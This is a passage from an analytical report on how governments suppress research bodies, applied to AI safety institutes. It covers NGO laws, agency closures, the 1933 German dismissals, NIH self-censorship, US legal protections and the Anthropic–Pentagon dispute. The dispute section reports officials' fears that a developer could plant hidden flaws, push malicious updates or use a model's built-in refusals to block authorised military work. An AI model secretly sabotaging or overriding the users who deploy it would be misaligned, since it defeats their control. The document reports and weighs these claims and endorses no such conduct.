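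The risk of a restrictive law was 12–15% lower in countries with about three times the average number of registered international NGOs. In Kenya, a dense coalition of local and international groups helped to block a bill against foreign funding. This evidence supports the theory that allies outside government make interference harder, though international NGOs may also prefer to register in countries that were never likely to restrict them.

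#### Laws or violence

Chaudhry, in *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022), asked when governments use legal restrictions and when they use violence. She covered all countries with at least 500,000 people from 1990 to 2013 and coded ten kinds of legal restriction. For violence, she counted Amnesty International's reports of state agents attacking dissidents, a category that includes NGO activists. Her models estimate how each factor relates to repression, holding the others constant.

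| Factor | Limits on foreign funding | Ban on political activity | Violence against activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competitive elections | More likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| More protests in the previous year | No clear effect | No clear effect | More |
| More democratic institutions | Less likely | Less likely | Less |
| More restrictions in neighbouring countries | More likely | More likely | Not included |
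| Greater dependence on aid | Less likely | No clear effect | Less |

Her coefficients imply that each step up a seven-point scale of electoral competition raises the odds of limits on foreign funding by about 31%. The odds of a ban on political activity rise by about 9%, but that estimate is fairly uncertain because it is only twice its standard error. Each additional protest is associated with about 4% more reported attacks in the following year.

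Chaudhry attributes the difference to the kind of threat. Violence can break up a protest immediately, but it may provoke a larger one, and officials may later face prosecution. A law takes months to pass, so it can't stop a protest already under way. However, it can weaken an NGO before the next election, and the public is likely to see it as ordinary regulation. It may also have a chilling effect without being enforced. The sponsor of Russia's 2015 law on "undesirable organisations" compared it to a weapon on the wall "that never fires".

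Competitive elections make restrictive laws more likely, while democracy makes them less likely. The models estimate these effects separately, so together they point to countries where the opposition could win but courts and other checks are weak. Established democracies also restrict NGOs, but usually in milder ways. Democracies banned political activity by NGOs in about 18% of the years in the data, compared with 29% for autocracies. They restricted foreign funding and support in about 2% of years, compared with 14% for autocracies.

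Dupuy and his colleagues found that more aid raised the risk of a funding law, while Chaudhry found that dependence on aid lowered it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a country can receive a lot of aid without depending on it. India, for example, receives billions of dollars in aid but does not depend on it because its economy is so large. Foreign money may make NGOs look threatening, but a government that badly needs the money may put up with them anyway. Christensen and Weinstein's finding about fear of retaliation fits this reading.

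Chaudhry also cites Bakke, Mitchell and Smidt (2020), who found that governments which had ratified human rights treaties but kept committing severe abuses restricted human rights organisations to avoid monitoring and hide their violations. By analogy, a government that had promised the public safe AI might have more reason to stop outsiders from testing it than one that had promised nothing. Bakke and her colleagues relied on US State Department human rights reports, which may understate abuses by countries friendly to the US.

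The protest counts come from *New York Times* reports and the violence counts from Amnesty International. A country that attracts foreign attention will tend to score high on both, so publicity may explain part of the link between protests and violence. Restrictive laws are easier to count, but their number gives little indication of how harshly officials apply them.

The data also stop in 2012 or 2013, and the best-studied restriction, on foreign money, hurts NGOs in poor countries most. Such a law would barely affect an American non-profit with American donors. The findings about elections and outside allies probably generalise better than those about aid.

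### Government agencies

In *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman used lists of American agencies from 1923 and 1973 to test the common assumption that government agencies never close. Of 421 agencies, only 27 had closed. But he missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so his sample favoured survivors. He also looked only at executive departments.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by following from its creation every agency he could find in the official *United States Government Manual*. His 426 agencies were all created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had closed by the end of that period. He gave the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure used in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, corrected the data by removing temporary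 agencies, two courts and some bodies that did not belong there. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227, or 57%, had closed.

#### How a yearly risk adds up

Both studies estimate a hazard rate. In yearly terms, this is the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is

(1 − h)¹⁰.

Neither study gives an average rate, but the corrected data show 227 closures over 6,299 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year). That makes h, the annual closure rate, roughly 3.6%. At that rate, out of 1,000 new agencies, 964 would survive the first year, 832 would survive five years and 693 would survive ten. About 31% would close within the decade, which is less than ten times the annual rate because an agency can close only once.

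Lewis estimated that an agency's hazard rate rises by 236% if one party controlled the White House and Congress when the agency was created and the other party later controls both. That would raise the annual rate from 3.6% to about 12%. If the higher rate lasted for one four-year term and the other six years were normal, 52% of agencies would close within the decade instead of 31%. This is only an illustration, because his increase is relative to a friendly, divided government, not to the average year.

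#### What raises or lowers the risk

The percentages below convert the two studies' published coefficients into changes in the yearly risk of closure.

| Feature | Lewis | Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | +67% | +62% |
| One party controls the White House and Congress | +95% | +65% |
| Wartime | +161% | +161% |
| Republican president | +46% | +95% |
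| Creation by statute | −52% | −65% |

A statute lowers an agency's risk of closure but does not remove it. Lewis compared agencies created by statute with those created by any executive action, while the later study compared them with those created by presidential order. In both studies, agencies that a president could close alone were much more likely to be closed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which is also in these data, was created by statute and still closed.

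Carpenter and Lewis argue that an agency's risk of closure should start low, rise to a peak and then fall as the surviving agencies prove themselves. In their account, politicians learn about an agency slowly, from rare failures or acts of disobedience, and wait until they have seen enough because closure is expensive and hard to undo. The traditional view was that new agencies are the most fragile and that the risk falls steadily as they gain supporters.

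Risk peaks at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in the fitted curves. The evidence that it rises at first is mixed. The fitted curves are clearly inconsistent with a steady decline from founding, but in the most flexible model the difference between the first and fifth years is only borderline statistically significant. If the pattern holds for the US institute, which opened in 2023, its years of highest risk are still ahead.

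Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be closed when the federal budget was healthier. An improvement of $100 billion in the budget balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a yearly risk of closure about 50% higher. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, because the government has to pay off staff and move programmes elsewhere. The result is not secure, because it weakens after allowing for the number of new agencies, some of which replace old ones. Still, it suggests that when the budget is comfortable, officials' usual claim that they are closing an agency to save money deserves some scrutiny.

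Neither study measures whether an agency is safer inside a department or outside it, although Lewis cites earlier work suggesting that regulators within cabinet departments fare better than independent commissions. A department gives an agency a powerful defender, but also a superior who can reorganise it. In Britain, between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that previous ministers had created. Agencies with some financial independence were safer, but those that met their performance targets were not.

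#### Suppression without closure

These closure rates are a poor estimate of the risk of suppression. Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the *Manual* and most research and educational bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health. Few of the agencies included do anything like safety research.

His definition of closure also misses most of the methods governments have used against scientists. He counted an agency as closed if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or moved intact to another department, counted as a survivor. By that rule, the US institute survived 2025, because it got a new name and mandate but stayed within NIST. The National Bureau of Standards would also have counted as a survivor in 1953, despite the ban on its battery publications, as would the Kaiser Wilhelm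 Society after the purge of 1933.

The same definition can also overstate the harm. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished in 1995, counts as a closure even though a new board in the Department of Transportation took over much of its work.

The data also do not record what an agency had found before it closed, so they cannot be used to test whether unwelcome findings raise the risk of closure, as theory suggests. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would come soon after visible failures or acts of disobedience. They suggested checking this against scandals, hearings and press reports, but did not do so. For a research body, the equivalent would be a dated list of its reports, including any that officials held back.

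## What dismissals and political pressure do to research

A research body can survive a purge and still do much worse work afterwards. That loss is hard to measure because governments don't choose their targets at random. If a laboratory publishes less after a purge, the purge may be the cause, or the laboratory may already have been in decline and therefore easier to attack. Economists avoided this problem by studying the German dismissals of 1933. They found serious harm to students but surprisingly little to the professors who kept their jobs.

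### How the dismissals became an experiment

Germany's civil service law of April 1933 created a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The law removed academics for their ancestry or politics, whatever the quality of their work, and some departments lost many more people than others. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used these differences to study mathematics. Fifteen of the country's 33 mathematics departments lost nobody in 1933 and 1934, while Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors. When the education minister later asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how the subject was doing there without Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics left.

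According to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese summary of Waldinger's later work, most academics did not know whether a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. Departments therefore probably treated the academics who were later dismissed much like everyone else, which makes it fairer to compare the years before and after 1933.

Across the country, 41 of 224 mathematics professors (18%) lost their posts. They were on average seven years younger than the colleagues who stayed, and more productive. Between 1925 and 1932 they wrote 31% of the articles the 224 professors published in leading journals, or 47% when articles are weighted by citations.

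Waldinger scored each professor by their articles from those eight years. He added up the citations those articles received in the fifty years after publication and divided the total by eight. A mathematician with two articles, cited ten times and six times, would score (10 + 6)/8 = 2. He measured a department's quality by its members' average score, so the measure changed only when people left or arrived.

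He then compared changes over time in departments with and without dismissals. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the share of doctoral students who published in a leading journal fell after 1933 from 30% to 16% in a department with dismissals, and from 20% to 17% in one without. The 3-point fall in the second department would reflect the Depression and general Nazi policy, which affected every department. The dismissals would then explain the other 11 points of the first department's fall, if the two departments would otherwise have followed the same trend.

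Professors move for ordinary reasons too, and an improving department may attract good professors and good students at the same time. Waldinger therefore used only the changes in faculty quality that the dismissals predicted, a technique called instrumental variables. In ten departments, the dismissed professors were weaker than average, so average quality rose as the departments shrank. This variation helps separate the effect of faculty quality from the effect of department size.

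### Students who lost their teachers

Waldinger's data cover 690 students who earned mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. The table's last column gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality, roughly a typical gap between departments. A fall of the same size would have the opposite effect.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation published in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
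| Full professor later in life | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| At least one citation in a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average citations in a lifetime | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for whole careers. They may partly reflect the best students going elsewhere after 1933, since German students often changed university. But even those who finished in 1938 had started in 1930 on average, before anyone could have chosen a department with the purge in mind. Excluding the Jewish students, who themselves suffered discrimination, did not change the results.

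The departments were also slow to recover. The law had formally retired many of the dismissed professors, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a salary for the same chair, so most vacancies stayed open for years.

### Colleagues who carried on

Waldinger also studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), he found no evidence that they became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. In a 2008 draft of the paper, he had also tried counting only colleagues in the same specialty, such as theoretical physics, and again found no evidence of an effect.

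Losing a co-author of average quality, however, reduced an average scientist's productivity by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the draft. He could not test the effect in mathematics because mathematicians rarely wrote together. The effect came entirely from partnerships active in the previous four years. Scientists who lost a very good co-author also published fewer papers outside that partnership, so the missing joint papers can't be the whole explanation.

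Another version of the paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, reconciles the findings on students and professors. Young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university, so they depend on their local colleagues, whereas an established chemist in Leipzig could discuss a problem by letter with someone in Munich. The same dismissal could therefore ruin a student's training but barely affect a professor in the same department.

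There is another possible reason why colleagues seemed unharmed, which is that losing a colleague also means losing a competitor. Borjas and Doran, in *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), put both forces into one model. Let m be the percentage change in the number of mathematicians, φ the strength of the benefit they get from one another's ideas, and s the share of output that depends on resources such as posts and computers. In the simplest version, if those resources stay fixed, the productivity of a remaining mathematician changes by

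(φ − s) × m.

If resources shrink in proportion to the staff, the change in productivity is φ × m. Suppose 10% of mathematicians leave, φ is 0.2 and s is 0.3. With fixed resources, those who remain become 1% more productive because each has more to work with. If the government also cuts posts and computers by 10%, they become 2% less productive. A purge combined with a budget cut should therefore leave the remaining mathematicians less productive than a purge alone.

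After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran measured how this affected the publications of those who stayed. Jewish mathematicians had stronger reasons to leave, so they used the share of a mathematician's peers who were Jewish to predict who would lose the most colleagues. When an extra 10% of the people working on a mathematician's topics emigrated, the mathematician published about 7% more. Losing people from the same institution, or an average collaborator, had no consistent effect. But among the 5% of mathematicians with the best collaborators, publications fell by 8% for every 10% of collaborators who emigrated.

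The Soviet émigrés chose to leave a collapsing economy, so the two cases are not that similar. But both show that the people who suffer when a good researcher is lost are that researcher's direct collaborators, who may be in another city.

### People and buildings

A department can decline even if its remaining members work as well as before, because it has lost the work of those who left. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with a second shock, the bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

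Facilities may still matter today, because modern science uses much more expensive equipment. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) looks at explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which anyone can buy on the market, recovered quickly, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler think Waldinger's bombed universities fit this pattern. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials, built up over time for a particular purpose, had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

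### What the émigrés took with them

Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated almost at once, and many eventually went to the United States. Famous ones often found jobs through their own contacts, while older and less well-known scholars struggled. Aid organisations helped, starting with the Academic Assistance Council, which William Beveridge founded in Britain in April 1933.

Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found in *Persecution and Escape* that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more professional ties to people who had left in 1933 or 1934. These early émigrés also drew others to the places where they had settled. Older ties had less effect than recent ones.

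Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014) used chemistry patents to study what the United States gained from the émigrés. According to a Cato Institute summary, the study divided inventions into 166 technology classes and compared American inventors' patents in the émigrés' fields with those in fields where other German chemists worked but no émigrés did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigré fields, and NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it stayed high into the 1950s.

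The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To address this, Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 to predict where émigrés would have an effect, and again found a substantial increase. Most of it came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. This resembles the German result in reverse, in that senior scientists made a difference mainly to newcomers.

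The 31% shows that a government can drive out researchers without destroying their research, and that another country may benefit. It doesn't estimate what Germany lost. It also doesn't show that the world came out ahead, since some of the émigrés' influence on young chemists would have happened in Germany if they had stayed.

### Pressure without any dismissals

Researchers may also change what they do even when nobody loses a job or a grant. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) studied American scientists whom politicians had singled out in 2003. That July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. He argued that research on devastating diseases deserved public money much more. The House rejected his amendment by two votes.

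In October members of Congress asked the NIH to justify ten grants, including Toomey's five. The next day a committee employee sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group, the Traditional Values Coalition, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The agency reviewed every grant on it anyway, defended them all and cancelled none.

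Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then sent a survey to all 162 people named in the two episodes. Between June and October 2006, 82 of them completed it. Of these, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people had changed careers or moved abroad because of the controversy.

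Most of the scientists regarded the new wording as cosmetic, and NIH staff often recommended it. But because it disguised their work, Kempner could not use the NIH's grant database to find out whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

Although 71% of respondents agreed that the controversy had produced a chilling effect, only 34% thought they were less likely to get NIH money themselves. Kempner attributes this to their confidence in how they had disguised their research. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again, because they thought only federal grants could pay for large projects. About 10% said they felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger, but even the defiant researchers censored themselves.

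People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate these figures. But three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, and they were presumably among the most frightened. Kempner thinks the bias could run in either direction. About 42 respondents had removed words. The share among all 162 people would be 26% if none of the 80 who didn't reply had removed words, and 75% if all of them had. For dropped studies, the same calculation gives 9% to 58%.

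The study also had no comparison group. Researchers often drop projects, and these people were recalling events from two or three years earlier. The interviews asked "How did this controversy change the way that you did research?", which implies that it did. Kempner accepts that her study can't prove cause and effect, but it is still good evidence that some scientists changed their work after a threat that officially came to nothing. She surveyed only people on the lists, so she may have missed others who saw what happened and changed their work too.

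### A small field that depends on access to models

Applying these results to AI safety research takes some guesswork. The field is young, so many of its researchers probably resemble the students in Waldinger's study more than the professors. If an institute loses the two or three people who know how to design a difficult test, the junior staff learning from them may suffer most. The plan to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House could harm the training of junior staff even if every report still came out on time. A minister who checked only the remaining staff's output would see little wrong for several years.

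Research is harder to destroy when the researchers can move to other jobs, but where they go affects whether their work stays public. The mathematicians who left Göttingen could still publish in journals that anyone could read, whereas a model tester who joins an AI company may do equally good work that the public never sees.

Departures may also lead to more departures, as they did among the academics Becker and colleagues studied, because the first people to leave can recommend their friends to a new employer. A few early resignations could start a decline like the one in the earlier worked example, where an institute under secrecy kept 90% of its quality in the first year and 30% later.

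Being able to change jobs protects researchers less when they need something only a government can provide. The scientists Kempner studied kept applying to the NIH because nobody else could fund their large projects. An AI researcher who needs a government's computers, or its access to unreleased models, is in a similar position.

That access is probably more like specialised equipment than like a building. An institute can replace ordinary computers, but it can't buy an unreleased model from another supplier, and its tests and working relationships with developers take time to build. Unlike a burnt-out laboratory, lost access can be restored by signing an agreement, but the institute can use it only if the people who knew how to run the tests are still there.

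The German data are also a poor guide to which research topics would disappear. The Nazi law dismissed mathematicians without regard to their topics, which is why economists can learn so much from it. A government that wanted to silence AI researchers would more likely remove those working on whatever embarrassed it. Work on one dangerous AI capability might then stop altogether with hardly any fall in total publications.

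Self-censorship among AI safety researchers would also be hard to count. Researchers can describe "safety" work as "security" work, as governments have done with their institutes, so a keyword search could show a change of subject when only the label had changed, or miss a real change. A useful survey would cover specific acts, such as dropping a planned test or delaying a report. It would need to include people who had left, and put the same questions to researchers in neighbouring fields whom no politician had criticised. Anonymity would be difficult, because in a team of thirty a respondent's speciality and leaving date may identify them.

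## What the law allows a government to do

American law protects researchers from their government to very different degrees, depending on whether the government employs them, funds them or has no formal connection with them. Government employees get the least protection.

### Staff and leaders of a government institute

In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo arguing that an affidavit used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He later claimed that his superiors had punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him. The majority held that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties aren't speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from discipline for those statements.

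Because writing test reports is part of a government model tester's official duties, her superiors can rewrite a report, withhold it or punish her for it without violating her right to free speech. The US Supreme Court left open whether the same rule applies to research and teaching at public universities.

Since 2012, whistleblower law has protected federal employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that the censorship is illegal or creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection can save a government tester's job, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish her report or let her give classified material to the press. Outsiders can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified material, internal deliberations and companies' confidential business information.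 Together, these exemptions may cover most of a report on an unreleased model.

The executive can usually change an institute's mandate too, if a department set that mandate by order. Officials must obey a statute, but if the statute requires an agency to study AI risks and doesn't require it to publish, whoever runs the agency can decide whether to publish.

The president can already remove most agency heads at will, as was the case for Allen Astin in 1953. Congress traditionally made a body more independent by putting it under a commission whose members the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't give that protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)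 explains that the majority overruled the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* and reasoned that anyone who wields executive power must answer to the president.

Unlike the FTC, a testing institute that relies on voluntary cooperation doesn't write binding rules, judge cases or sue companies. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power, though it said that an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that only tested models and published the results could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The argument would be much weaker for a commission that could force developers to hand over their models, so a testing body with that power might have to be less independent.

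On the same day, the Court ruled against the president's removal of a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Court also cited the central bank's distinct history, which an AI institute does not share. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, or what will happen to civil servants' job security. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, a quorum for decisions or a supermajority vote. These rules make it harder for the body to act under any leadership, not only a new one.

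### What a grant can require

Under two Supreme Court decisions, the government can decide what its money pays for, but it can't use that money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped clinics from using federal family-planning funds to counsel patients about abortion. The clinics could still offer that counselling in a separate programme with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that organisations fighting HIV with federal funds adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution.

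Suppose a non-profit gets $1 million from the government and $4 million from donors. Under *Rust*, officials can require it to spend the government's $1 million only on testing AI models' hacking ability. Under *Alliance for Open Society*, they can't make the non-profit declare that AI regulation is harmful, or stop it from using the other $4 million to criticise the government.

It is less clear whether officials can control the findings of the research they fund. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge in Washington struck down a contract term that would have let officials block Stanford from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. He thought *Rust* did not justify that restriction. The ruling is the closest precedent for a grant-funded AI laboratory, but other courts don't have to follow it because it came from a trial judge.

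When *Alliance for Open Society* returned to the Supreme Court in 2020, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliates of American ones. An American agency could therefore impose a condition on a non-profit's legally separate London affiliate that it couldn't impose on the New York office.

The government can also end a grant. In August 2025 the Supreme Court indicated, in a five-to-four emergency order about medical research, that researchers who want terminated grants reinstated probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money. A laboratory that wins there after two years may be paid, but by then its staff may have left without doing the research.

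### Pressure on private organisations

An official who can't punish a private research group directly might put pressure on its bank, its donors or the companies that give it access to models. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials can criticise an organisation and urge others to cut ties with it, but they can't threaten them with legal action to suppress the organisation's views.

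An American commerce secretary could therefore publicly call a non-profit's tests alarmist, but couldn't tell an AI company that an investigation would go away if the company cut off the non-profit's access. The non-profit might never learn of such a conversation, though, and without evidence it would be unlikely to win in court. A few weeks after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court threw out a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had harmed them. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

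Tax law is a more direct threat. Most American research non-profits are exempt from tax, and their donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke the exemption if, for example, the organisation supports a candidate or lobbies too much. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court also allowed revocation for conduct that clearly violated a fundamental public policy, in that case the policy against racial discrimination in education, but a president's support for AI does not amount to such a policy.

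The IRS must examine the organisation, propose revoking its tax-exempt status and consider an internal appeal before the organisation can go to court. It is a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, or to stop an audit. These formal protections are fairly good, but they do little to protect a charity's income during the case. If the charity loses, each individual donor can deduct no more than $1,000 of what they gave during the court case. A charity that depends on three rich donors could run out of money before a judge hears its case.

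### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in two courts. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

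On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes. On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the other.

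#### The government's security case

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a weapon, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. It denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, a spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

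Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also argued that an AI model is a "black box" and that its developer could build hidden flaws or restrictions into the next version. Other developers could do the same, so the department has to trust its suppliers, and Michael gave three reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He said that the company had suggested officers call it in real time for permission to go beyond its limits, that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that it had used the negotiations for publicity.

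Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without commenting publicly. The Pentagon had known Amodei's opinions on AI safety for years and acted only after the refusal. It also kept negotiating after he went public, which would be odd if it had been acting because of his speech.

#### The retaliation claim

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that refusing contract terms isn't speech in itself, but that the retaliation claim could still succeed.

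Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She relied heavily on what the officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

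The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two disputed restrictions were in force. Three days before Hegseth called the company a threat, he had considered treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, to protect critical software.

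The government narrowed its technical argument in court. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then relied on the risk of a malicious update. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

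Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory authority. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as covering covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

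Lin's evidence about motive is strong, but the timing helps the government somewhat. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract terms. Lin answered that newspapers had already reported the dispute by then. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, which Lin took to mean that accepting the terms would not have saved the company.

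#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned a broader 2018 statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the statute could apply even if Anthropic wasn't hostile. The company had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use them to block work that the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".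 They thought the statute covered Anthropic's conduct regardless of its motives.

The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. It treated any failure to hear Anthropic first as harmless, because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the statute covers.

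The courts disagreed partly because of different wording, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the majority's reading seems too broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading the Pentagon could apply the label to any of them. The reasoning on harmless error is troubling because it gives the least protection to people whose judge has already made up his mind.

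On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies can still use Claude.

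The designation didn't stop any research or hide any findings, so it wasn't suppression. But Anthropic's refusal rested partly on its own tests of what Claude could do reliably, and the company suffered after explaining this publicly. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chilling effect on "professional debate" about the technology's risks.

### Secrecy and export controls

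American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. People who sign secrecy agreements to see classified information may have to submit their writing for review even after they leave their jobs. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted, although the government did not claim the book contained any secrets. A model tester who signed such an agreement could likewise be penalised for publishing without review, even if the work contained no secrets.

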